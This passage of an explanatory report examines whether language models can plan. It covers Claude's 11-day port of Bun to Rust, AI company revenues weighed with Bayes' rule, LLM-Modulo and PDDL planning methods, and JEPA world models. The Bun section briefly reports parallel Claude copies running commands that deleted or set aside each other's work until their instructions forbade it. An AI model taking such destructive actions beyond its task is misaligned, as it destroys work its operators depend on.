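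### The port of Bun

One well-documented project shows the division of work better than any of these averages. Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. The Rust language detects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He thinks the job would have taken a small team a year.

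1. Sumner chose the goal and the strategy. Claude would translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old code.
2. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this discussion into a written guide. It also went through the code to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
3. Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
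4. Sixty-four copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, two copies that had not written it looked for faults, and another fixed what they found.
5. Claude corrected the errors that the Rust compiler reported, and then worked until Bun passed its existing tests.

The first attempt at the fourth step went wrong within about two minutes because the copies ran commands that set aside or deleted each other's work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands. For most of the 11 days, he watched the process and read samples of the output. When he found a fault, he usually had Claude change the process that produced it instead of repairing the code by hand.

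Claude did more planning here than the models did in METR's first trial. It wrote the guide, analysed the whole code base and worked through thousands of errors that nobody had listed in advance. But Sumner made the decisions that shaped the project, and the job was unusually easy to divide and check. Unlike a team designing a new product, Claude had old code that already specified what almost every new file had to do, and tests containing a million separate checks that did not depend on the programming language.

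Bun's Rust port works well enough for everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside it. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published by The Pragmatic Engineer, stresses how much preparation the rewrite took. The port shows what an expert can get done with a model on a suitable job, but a published success doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

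### What the companies earn

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so the public figures for its revenue come from its executives, investors and anonymous sources.

The yearly figure in the table comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, and the nine-month figure from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives Anthropic's latest run rate. OpenAI's older figures come from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, and the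 newest from Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

| Company | Amount | Period | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion revenue | 2025 | Annual accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check |
| Anthropic | $33.24 billion revenue | January to September 2026 | Company-stated, in the amended prospectus; the rules allow unaudited figures for part of a year |
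| Anthropic | $81 billion run rate | 31 October 2026 | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion run rate | End of 2025 | Stated by its finance chief |
| OpenAI | Over $40 billion run rate | August 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion run rate | September 2026 | Press report, not audited |

A run rate projects a short period's revenue over a whole year. If Anthropic calculated its figure from a single month, it took in about $6.75 billion that month. The companies calculate run rates differently, which recently misled investors. Business Today explains that they heard OpenAI's revenue had grown by 70%, applied this to an assumed $40 billion and got about $70 billion. The correct figure was about $50 billion.

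Even exact revenue figures don't show who planned the work. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic earns its revenue mainly from subscriptions and usage charges. When customers pay by use, an agent that finds the answer on its tenth attempt can, in the short run, bring in more revenue than one that plans well and succeeds on its first. Customers will eventually switch if a rival's agent is more efficient.

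### How far revenue should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule can measure how much such evidence supports general ability. It multiplies the odds someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that language models have general ability and that they have only a narrow but valuable skill. Strong revenue from coding might have a probability of 0.9 if the models have general ability and 0.7 if their skill is narrow. The second number is high because programming suits language models unusually well. Seeing strong revenue would then multiply the person's even odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the probability of general ability from 50% to only about 56%.

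| Evidence | Probability if ability is general | Probability if skill is narrow | Belief in general ability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coding revenue | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| The same, if narrow skill would seldom earn so much | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Success on a test that narrow skill would seldom pass | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities, but they show where people can reasonably disagree. An optimist might object that 0.7 reflects hindsight, because before 2022 hardly anyone expected a program with a narrow skill to earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Replacing 0.7 with 0.3 raises belief to 75%. A sceptic can answer that companies already paid programmers large sums, so a tool that did even part of their work was always going to sell.

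The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gives general ability a 10% chance would raise that to 12.5% based on the coding revenue, but to 47% after the more demanding test. This may be why revenue figures rarely persuade people who weren't already inclined to agree.

More revenue of the same kind adds little evidence of general reasoning and planning ability. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.29 for each of ten quarters of strong sales, which would raise belief in that ability from 50% to over 92%. If a narrow programming skill explains why one bank pays for a coding agent, it also explains why the next bank does, and why both renew. Each new quarter counts as separate evidence only to the extent that its sales would be surprising if the models had only narrow skill.

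### Breadth of paid use

Defenders of the commercial argument can reply that paid use across many kinds of work is better evidence of general ability than the amount of revenue. A model with a narrow skill might earn billions from programmers, but it would be unlikely to sell equally well to lawyers, nurses and warehouse managers. If such broad use had a probability of 0.8 under general ability and 0.3 under narrow skill, observing it would raise the probability of general ability from 50% to 73%.

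Much of the published evidence is about how many companies pay for language models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. But nearly every large company employs programmers, so all of them could be buying the same narrow skill. Spending is also concentrated. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from January to September.

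Some details in Anthropic's prospectus suggest that programming is a large part of what customers buy. IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* reports that the top 5% of business customers using Claude Code, ranked by spending, pay about 20 times as much a month as ordinary customers without it. Comparing the biggest spenders in one group with ordinary customers in another exaggerates the difference, so the figure can't show what share of revenue comes from code. The same report says that over half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year use both Anthropic's developer platform and its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But Claude Code is one of those applications, so a customer can use both only to write software.

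OpenAI's revenue comes from a wider range of products, including consumer subscriptions and some advertising. Subscriptions show that many people find the models useful for something. Advertising is weaker evidence, because what advertisers pay depends more on audience size than on how well the model reasons.

The McKinsey survey comes closest to measuring how widely agents are used across kinds of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of the survey's 1,719 respondents had organisations that were scaling agents in information technology, 11% in knowledge management (organising and finding what a firm knows), 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Agents are about as common in knowledge management as in software engineering, which counts against the idea that they are useful only for writing code. But knowledge management also consists largely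 of work with text, and the figures show only how many organisations were scaling agents, not how difficult the work was or how much supervision it involved.

The low figure for manufacturing fits LeCun's expectation that language models will be weakest in the physical world, though it may also reflect slow purchasing or old machinery. High figures in every field would not settle premise 4 either, since developers can train a model separately for each profitable field. Paid use in a field that developers had not specially trained the models for would be stronger evidence that skill carries over from one field to another.

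### Profits

Weak profits would not show that language models lack general ability. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while its revenue grew by 47%. This loss is not evidence that its models became worse at reasoning, because profit also depends on computing costs, spending on the next model and competitors' prices. If several companies sold models that could do any office job, competition might push prices down to the cost of running them, leaving the companies with almost no profit.

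Some of the reported losses have even less to do with what the models can do. Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but according to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because investors thought the company was worth more. The operating loss was only $693 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the business profitable for most purposes because it took in more cash than it spent on operations. Mint reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs don't expect a full year of positive free cash flow, which also subtracts investment, until 2030. They disagree about whether Anthropic is a good business, but neither view shows whether Claude can plan.

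## How the newer planning methods work

Engineers who need dependable plans can use something other than a language model for part of the planning. One family of methods, which Kambhampati favours, combines a language model with exact programs such as validators and classical planners. In the other, which LeCun favours, a neural network learns from recordings to predict what actions do, and a search program uses those predictions to test possible plans.

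### Propose, check, repair

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo puts a language model in a loop with programs that check its plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out the scheme. On the three-block task from the Blocksworld example, it could run like this:

1. The language model reads the task and proposes the invalid plan from that example, which puts A on B too early.
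2. The language model, or another copy of it, translates the plan into the notation that the validator reads.
3. The validator goes through the plan and stops at the fifth action, because A is sitting on B.
4. A controller program turns this into a new prompt, which repeats the task and adds that the fifth action fails and why.
5. The language model proposes another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every required check or the allowed rounds run out.

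A checker's feedback can be just "try again", a single error or a full list of errors, and some checkers can also suggest a repair. A travel plan might have to pass one checker for the budget and another for the timetable. Language models may assess style, but only exact checkers determine whether the plan is correct.

People help to describe the domain and clarify the goal, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning without noticing. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was similarly getting the answers from his questioners, who unknowingly gave them away by their posture.

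The loop is sound, meaning any plan it returns is valid under the description the validator uses. It is not complete, because the language model may never propose a valid plan even when one exists. In results from 2023, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks with up to 15 rounds of feedback, but only about 10% of those with changed names.

Both figures are lower than repeated attempts alone would suggest. GPT-4, the leading model of that time, solved 34% of the ordinary tasks and 4% of the renamed ones in one attempt after seeing an example. If it had those same chances on every attempt at every task, it would solve 99.8% of the ordinary tasks and nearly half of the renamed ones within 15 attempts, even without feedback. The model must have had almost no chance of solving some tasks, and a validator can't help with those.

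Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that when a classical planner can solve a problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computing. The loop is more useful where software can check a solution but can't search for one efficiently. Their main example is programming, where no planner can find the right repair for a large software project, but tests can reject many wrong ones. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again is therefore a form of LLM-Modulo, though tests are much weaker than a validator that checks every condition.

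### Describing the task for a planner

A language model can also write only the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. One language model turns an ordinary description into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, then into PDDL files. A planner attempts the task and a validator reports errors. The model then chooses a specialised agent, such as one for PDDL syntax or one for timing, to make repairs, with at most four rounds per task. Finally, a model translates the plan back into English.

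The team compared this system with the same models planning alone. The percentages for PlanBench are averages over three runs of 50 tasks each:

| PlanBench task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots: move and stack crates | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics: deliver packages | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
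| Blocksworld, names changed | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, names changed | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner are suspicious because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone on the same four tasks, against about 28% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning, which would make this a poor measure of what it can do alone. The result still shows that a model that plans badly can describe the task well enough for a separate planner to use.

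The grading was also imperfect. GPT-5-mini graded each plan by comparing it, in English, with a reference answer. When the team graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the score on a single set of tasks varied by up to 12 points. That variation is too small to explain a rise from 7% to 100%, but it makes small differences in the study meaningless.

Writing PDDL can also make a capable model perform worse. On hard Sokoban puzzles, the system raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. It helped little or not at all when GPT-5.4 had to fit meetings or trips around many constraints. The system helps only if the planner prevents more errors than the translation into PDDL introduces.

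A mistake in the PDDL can be hard to notice. In the van task, driving should put the van at the new place and remove it from the old one. Suppose the model leaves out the second effect. After one trip, the van counts as being at both the depot and the shop. Even if the van has room for only one parcel, the planner can deliver ten with a single drive by loading each at the depot and unloading it at the shop before loading the next. A validator that uses the same faulty file will approve this plan.

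*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's plans in a simulator that is separate from the description used to produce them, and that the agent never sees while it works. The agent gets a task in English and a list of action names, and has to work out each action's conditions and effects itself. It can write and edit PDDL, check the syntax, run a planner and use another model to check whether the resulting plan makes sense.

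The agent solved 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains that the team had held back for testing. Language models that planned directly solved up to 74.5%, and the team's adaptations of earlier PDDL-writing methods solved up to 45.3%. In one new domain, a robot had to sort coloured rings onto pegs, and models often overlooked the rule that a ring can't come off while another sits on top of it. The English description doesn't state this rule, so a model has to supply it from what it knows about rings and pegs. This method requires a good deal of common sense from the language model but little skill at search.

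### Writing a guide for the search

A language model can help the planner search instead of describing the task. Most planners use a heuristic, a formula that estimates how much work remains from a given state, and explore the states with low estimates first. Researchers usually design heuristics that work for any domain, but a language model can write one for a particular domain in a few minutes.

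*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a form of planning where the user also supplies recipes for dividing large tasks into smaller ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic for Depots, where trucks and hoists move crates. It counts five actions to bring a crate from another depot and four more for each crate on top of it, since each of those has to be lifted, loaded, unloaded and dropped. A crate at another depot with two crates on top gets an estimate of 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 actions. The true number may be lower, because one truck can carry several crates on the same trip, but the estimate only has to point the search in a useful direction.

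For each domain, the researchers gave a model the formal description, the smallest and largest test problems, and an example of a heuristic from another domain. The model wrote several candidate programs, and the researchers ran each on the smallest problem for up to a minute and discarded those that failed. Every planner then had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each of 180 problems in seven domains.

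| Method | Problems solved, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Heuristics by Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 |
| Heuristics by Gemini 3 Flash | 148 |
| Generated heuristics, model and search method fixed in advance | 143 |
| Two standard heuristics in the same planner | 132 and 130 |
| PANDA, a leading specialised planner, in its best setup | 153 |

The scores of 148 count a problem as solved if any of three search methods solved it, so a user would have to run all three to match them. The standard heuristics were scored the same way, so the comparison with them is fair. The setup fixed in advance is closer to practical use, although it still takes the best of the chosen model's candidate programs for each problem. It beat the better standard heuristic by 11, which is a useful but modest lead, and PANDA was still ahead of it.

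The generated heuristics helped most where the standard estimate did not take the current state into account. That estimate assumes the shortest recipe for each remaining task, which is often the recipe for a task that is already done. In a domain about mixing drinks, the planner typically examined only a fiftieth as many states with the best generated heuristic. In Towers, a version of the Tower of Hanoi, the recipes never leave more than one option, so a heuristic could not improve the search.

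Of the 928 candidate programs, only 482 solved at least one problem, and 365 did not fit the planner's interface. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic in five of the six domains tested. A bad heuristic can make the search too slow to finish within the limit, but it can't produce an invalid plan or exclude the only solution, because the planner still applies the exact rules for every action and never discards a state for having a high estimate.

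### Build once, use many times

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the main conference on automated planning, argues that language models should help to build planners instead of producing each plan. A model that plans directly has to start again for every task. A planner built with its help can solve many tasks without calling the model again, and engineers can test and maintain it like other software. If building a planner took $42 of model calls, and direct planning cost 42 cents a task, as it did with o1-preview in 2024, the two approaches would have cost the same in model calls after 100 tasks.

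Katz and colleagues distinguish three ways to use a language model for planning. The model can write PDDL for an existing planner. It can write the parts of a search program: a function that lists the states reachable from the current state, another that recognises the goal, and perhaps a heuristic. Or it can write a policy, a program that directly solves every task of a certain kind. The short programs that Lawsen obtained for 15 disks in the Tower of Hanoi dispute are close to such policies.

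To write a policy, a model first describes a strategy and then turns it into code. In early versions of this method, the model's strategy was sometimes wrong, and its code followed that strategy faithfully. A later version therefore has the model write the strategy as pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program, and trace it on test cases before writing the real program, because mistakes are easier to fix at that stage.

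The exact parts of these systems guarantee different things:

| What the language model writes | What the exact software guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, which a validator checks | Accepted plans are valid under the given description | The model never finds a valid plan, or the description is wrong |
| PDDL, which a planner solves | The plan is valid under that PDDL | The PDDL misdescribes the task |
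| A heuristic for a sound planner | The plan is valid under the given description | The search runs out of time or memory |
| The list of reachable states, or a complete policy | Only what the tests or a separate validator can establish | The program fails on an untested case |

No method in the table guarantees that the description matches the world. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends payments through an app. The agent may have to query the app to check whether a payment is possible, and "pay all my friends" refers to an unknown number of people. Standard PDDL requires the objects and the starting state to be specified in advance. Policies written as code handle such cases better because they can combine observations, actions and loops, but they are also the hardest to verify.

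When one of these systems succeeds, the planner or validator is partly responsible. Success is therefore good evidence that language models can be useful in planning, but weaker evidence that they plan by themselves. Still, recognising which rules matter and writing them down correctly is part of reasoning, and people have always had to do this for classical planners.

### Learning what actions do

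PDDL suits tasks whose actions someone can describe in words. It is much less suitable for pushing an oddly shaped block across a table, where the effect of a push depends on the angle, the point of contact and the friction. A world model learns such effects from recordings. LeCun's version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes a small JEPA.

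Their system has two neural networks. The encoder turns a camera picture into a list of 192 numbers, called its representation or embedding. The predictor predicts the next picture's representation from an action and the representations of recent pictures. Both train on recordings of pictures and actions, which don't have to show anyone succeeding at a task. The encoder has about 5 million weights and the predictor about 10 million, so the model is thousands of times smaller than a large language model and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

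For each step in a recording, the training program encodes the next picture and measures the squared distance between the resulting representation and the predicted one. It then adjusts both networks to reduce that distance. The representation doesn't have to contain enough detail to redraw the picture, so the encoder can ignore whatever doesn't help prediction.

The encoder could also ignore what is in the pictures and give every one the representation (0, 0, …, 0). The predictor can then always predict zeros and never be wrong. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed model has a perfect training score but is useless for planning, because every plan appears to end exactly at the goal.

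Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse:

- They can train the encoder in advance by another method and then freeze it, so that it can't collapse while the predictor trains. The drawback is that it can't adapt to the new task either.
- They can compare predictions with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, and not let the training adjust that copy directly. This often works, but nobody fully understands why.
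- They can add terms to the training objective that reward variety. An earlier system, PLDM, had seven terms altogether, which made training unstable and hard to tune.

LeWorldModel uses one added term. It pushes the representations of many different pictures towards a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The objective is

prediction error + λ × departure from the Gaussian shape,

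where λ, usually 0.1, sets how much the second term counts. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so the program projects it onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. If all pictures had the same representation, every line would have a single point instead of a bell curve, and the penalty would be large.

### One planning cycle

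The system plans toward a goal that the user supplies as a picture. It encodes this picture and the current one, then looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones.

Suppose the representation is a single number equal to a block's position. The block is at 0, the goal is 3, and the model has learned that each action adds its value to the position. The planner begins with four random two-action sequences. The last column gives the squared distance between the predicted final position and the goal.

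| Round | Actions | Predicted positions | Squared distance to goal | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1 | 1, 0 | 9 | No |
| 1 | +2, +2 | 2, 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1, +2 | −1, 1 | 4 | No |
| 1 | +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | +1.2, +1.9 | 1.2, 3.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | +1.8, +0.9 | 1.8, 2.7 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2 | +1.0, +1.6 | 1.0, 2.6 | 0.16 | No |
| 2 | +2.1, +1.4 | 2.1, 3.5 | 0.25 | No |

1. The planner rolls out each sequence, which means that it feeds every predicted position back into the model to predict the next one.
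2. It keeps the two sequences that end closest to the goal. Their average is +1.5 for both actions.
3. It samples four new sequences around that average, with a spread that matches the two it kept, and scores them in the same way.
4. After the second round, it stops and takes the best sequence, +1.2 and +1.9. A real planner would use many more samples and rounds.
5. The robot carries out only the first action, +1.2. The block slips a little and stops at 1.0 instead of 1.2.
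6. The planner encodes a new picture and starts again from 1.0, so the slip doesn't carry over into the rest of the plan.

Like LLM-Modulo, this cycle proposes plans and evaluates them before acting. But the evaluator is a learned model that may be wrong, so even a plan with a perfect score isn't guaranteed to work. Frequent replanning corrects small errors but can't undo an action that has already broken something.

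### From robot arms to small models

V-JEPA 2, the video model that directed a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories, plans towards a picture of the goal in much the same way. Its encoder learned from the video and its predictor from the robot recordings. This division makes sense because video without action labels is plentiful and robot recordings are scarce, but it requires an enormous first stage of training.

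LeWorldModel skips that stage. Maes and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. In the best known, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel did better on Push-T than both PLDM and DINO-WM, a world model whose frozen encoder was trained on about 142 million images. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mostly because it represents each image with about 200 times fewer units.

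DINO-WM was slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm in three dimensions. Both rivals beat LeWorldModel in the easiest environment, where an agent only has to get from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment varies in too few ways to match a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so the term that prevents collapse distorts the representation.

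The team also checked whether the model had learned any physics. A linear formula could recover the T-shaped block's location from the representation almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) and its angle fairly well (0.90). When an object suddenly jumped, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments tested, so the model had evidently learned that objects don't jump, at least in these small worlds. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

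### Subgoals for longer tasks

LeWorldModel plans well only over short distances. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Push-T from starting points 25 and 75 steps before the end of successful recordings. It succeeded in 94.5% of attempts from 25 steps but only 3.5% from 75. Longer plans involve far more possible combinations of actions, and errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones.

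FF-JEPA adds a second model that predicts a subgoal, which is what the situation should look like 25 steps from now. LeWorldModel then plans actions to reach it, and after 25 steps the second model predicts another subgoal. A driver crossing a country plans similarly, choosing the next town first and the individual turns later.

| Method | 25 steps from the goal | 75 steps from the goal | Random starting position |
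|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone | 94.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| With subgoals, simple version | 77.0% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| With subgoals, diffusion version | 96.1% | 91.8% | 82.4% |

Each figure comes from 256 attempts, so successes on the long task rose from 9 to 235. The diffusion version gradually turns random noise into a series of three subgoals. Its 91.8% success rate is about what one would expect from joining short plans together. If each of three 25-step stretches succeeded independently 96.1% of the time, all three would succeed 88.7% of the time, and the planner had enough extra steps to recover from some failures.

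The subgoal model learned the intermediate steps from recordings of successful attempts at this task, rather than working them out from the world model's knowledge of physics. Because the recordings all lead to the same kind of ending, the subgoal model doesn't need a picture of the goal, but it also can't produce steps toward a different goal without new recordings. Its diffusion version is almost three times as large as the world model it guides. The results cover only one simulated task, and Masip and colleagues call them preliminary.

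However, the method does not need many recordings. When the researchers trained the diffusion version on 200 carefully selected successes instead of 8,318, it still succeeded from 76.2% of the random starting positions. The recordings for the subgoal model also don't need action labels, so videos of people doing a task might eventually work if the encoder can represent them.

### When does a JEPA recover the real state?

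A planner that measures distance between representations needs that distance to reflect distance in the world. If two very different arm positions had nearly the same representation, the planner might stop at the wrong one. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, distances between the encoder's representations do reflect distances in the world.

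The analysis of LeJEPA, a training method, assumes a world with a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown process turns these variables into pictures, and the encoder receives only the pictures. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give successive pictures similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. It uses no predictor and no actions.

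The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent, follow a Gaussian distribution, and change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where z is the present value of a variable, z′ is the next one, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between them. The noise is also Gaussian. If training then reaches its optimum, the representation equals the hidden variables up to a rotation or a reflection.

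The proof uses the fact that distorted variables are harder to predict. Any function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the variable has a correlation of ρ from one picture to the next, the linear part also has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A representation whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear one. Training rewards similarity between the representations of successive pictures, so it favours the undistorted version.

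Rotating a representation doesn't affect a planner that uses only distances, because the distances stay the same. For example, turning the point (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which is still 5 units from the origin. Klindt and colleagues prove that, for such a planner, the best plan in the rotated representation is also the best plan in the real variables. The proof covers only cost functions that a rotation leaves unchanged. If the cost function weights one joint's movement twice as heavily as another's, planning requires identifying which direction in the representation corresponds to each joint. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a way to recover each variable separately.

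Klindt and colleagues prove that, in the class of worlds they consider, only a Gaussian distribution of the hidden variables gives this guarantee. They also tested a simulated arm with two joints. A linear formula linking the joint angles and the representation explained up to 95% of the variation when they sampled the arm's positions from a Gaussian distribution, but at most about half when the pictures came from an arm pursuing goals. The resulting plans were also less direct in the second case.

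The theorem works best with recordings of nearly random movement, which is in tension with FF-JEPA, whose subgoal model learns from purposeful and successful attempts. An engineer might need both kinds of recording. The theorem also concerns only the encoder. It assumes that the planner knows how actions change the hidden variables, but the predictor still has to learn this. LeWorldModel's success on Push-T suggests that planning can work well enough without the theorem's exact conditions, although the theorem no longer guarantees it in that case.

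### Predicting pictures instead

Generative world models predict the full camera image. Maes and colleagues list several that simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike, and others, such as Genie, that create new interactive environments. Some developers use these models to train agents. An agent learns by trial and error inside the simulation, then acts without using the world model. LeWorldModel, by contrast, is not trained for a particular task and uses its world model to search each time it acts.

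The argument for JEPA is that predicting every pixel wastes computation. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and most of them may describe the texture of a table or the leaves outside a window. LeWorldModel predicts only 192 numbers per picture, so trying out thousands of action sequences takes much less computation.

Predicting pictures has advantages too. A person watching a predicted video can see that a cup passes through a table, but can't see that in a list of 192 numbers. A compact representation may also leave out details that matter. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the pictures showed the general scene correctly but did not fully preserve details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Losing the angle may be harmless when the arm pushes a block, but a gripper at the wrong angle can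 miss a cup's handle.

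## What a new planning method would have to show

LeWorldModel scored best on simulated tasks with goals only 25 steps away. A robot that clears a table has to plan much further ahead, and it will encounter cups and lighting that were not in its training data. Several groups tested world models under harder conditions in 2026, and their results suggest what evidence a planning method needs, whether it uses a world model or a language model.

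### Distance to the goal

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how distant a goal can be before a world model stops giving useful advice. They trained predictors on top of five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1. Most of their tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or turning a dial. The measurement worked like this:

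1. The researchers chose a moment in a successful run by an expert program and noted the five control steps that the expert took next.
2. They added 100 random five-step alternatives.
3. The world model imagined what each sequence would lead to. A sequence's score was the smallest distance between any of its five imagined states and a target, which was what the expert saw some number of steps later.
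4. They counted how many random sequences scored better than the expert's. If no more than 10 in 100 did on average, the target was within the model's "plannable range".

The range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, but the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. With V-JEPA 2.1 and a target 20 steps away, about a third of the random sequences beat the expert's. For closing a drawer, about three quarters did, which is worse than choosing at random.

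A predictor 81 times as large made better predictions but had the same range. Training the predictor on rollouts of more than five steps didn't help either. Predicting further ahead during planning did help. With 20-step rollouts, the expert's sequence beat every random one, even for targets 20 steps away. But random sequences are easy to beat. When the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's own sequence, between 12% and 25% of them still beat it, depending on the size of the changes.

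Ranking actions is also easier than completing a task. The next table shows how often V-JEPA 2.1 completed 16 tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| Steps imagined | New picture after each step? | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Picture of the finished task | 23% |
| 5 | Yes | Picture of the finished task | 30% |
| 30, with the same total computation | Yes | Picture of the finished task | 47% |
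| 30, with six times the computation | Yes | Picture of the finished task | 52% |
| 5 | Yes | Expert's subgoals, five steps ahead | 76% |

The subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's successful run from the same starting position. The 76% is therefore evidence that the planner can reach a nearby goal, but not that it can work out which nearby goals lead to a distant one. FF-JEPA produces its own subgoals, but it learned to do so from recordings of the same task. To support a claim of long-range planning, a new method would have to find its own subgoals in tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

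A success rate measured at one distance also doesn't show how quickly a method gets worse as the goal moves farther away. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Latent Space*, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on five tasks and found that its average success fell from 59.1% to 38.6% when the goal moved from 50 to 100 steps away. Its success fell from 56% to 20% on Push-T, the block-pushing task, but hardly changed on the cube-moving task. Their own model, Dual-WM, fell from 84.4% to 69.5%. Developers should therefore report success for each task at several distances.

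### A perfect model as a control

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether prediction errors explained their planner's failures by replacing its world model with the simulator that runs the tasks. The planner could then try each action sequence in a copy of the simulation, which eliminated prediction errors, but it still looked only five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when subgoals were five steps ahead. When they were 20 steps ahead, it succeeded in 41%, compared with 40% using the learned world model.

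The predictions were perfect in both cases, so the drop comes from how the planner scores the predicted outcomes. Suppose a robot's hand is 6 centimetres from a handle, with a partition in between, and the way round takes 20 steps. In the first five steps, the correct route never brings the hand closer than 6 centimetres, but pushing against the partition brings it within 1 centimetre. A planner that rewards closeness over those five steps will push against the partition, even if a perfect simulator predicts both outcomes correctly.

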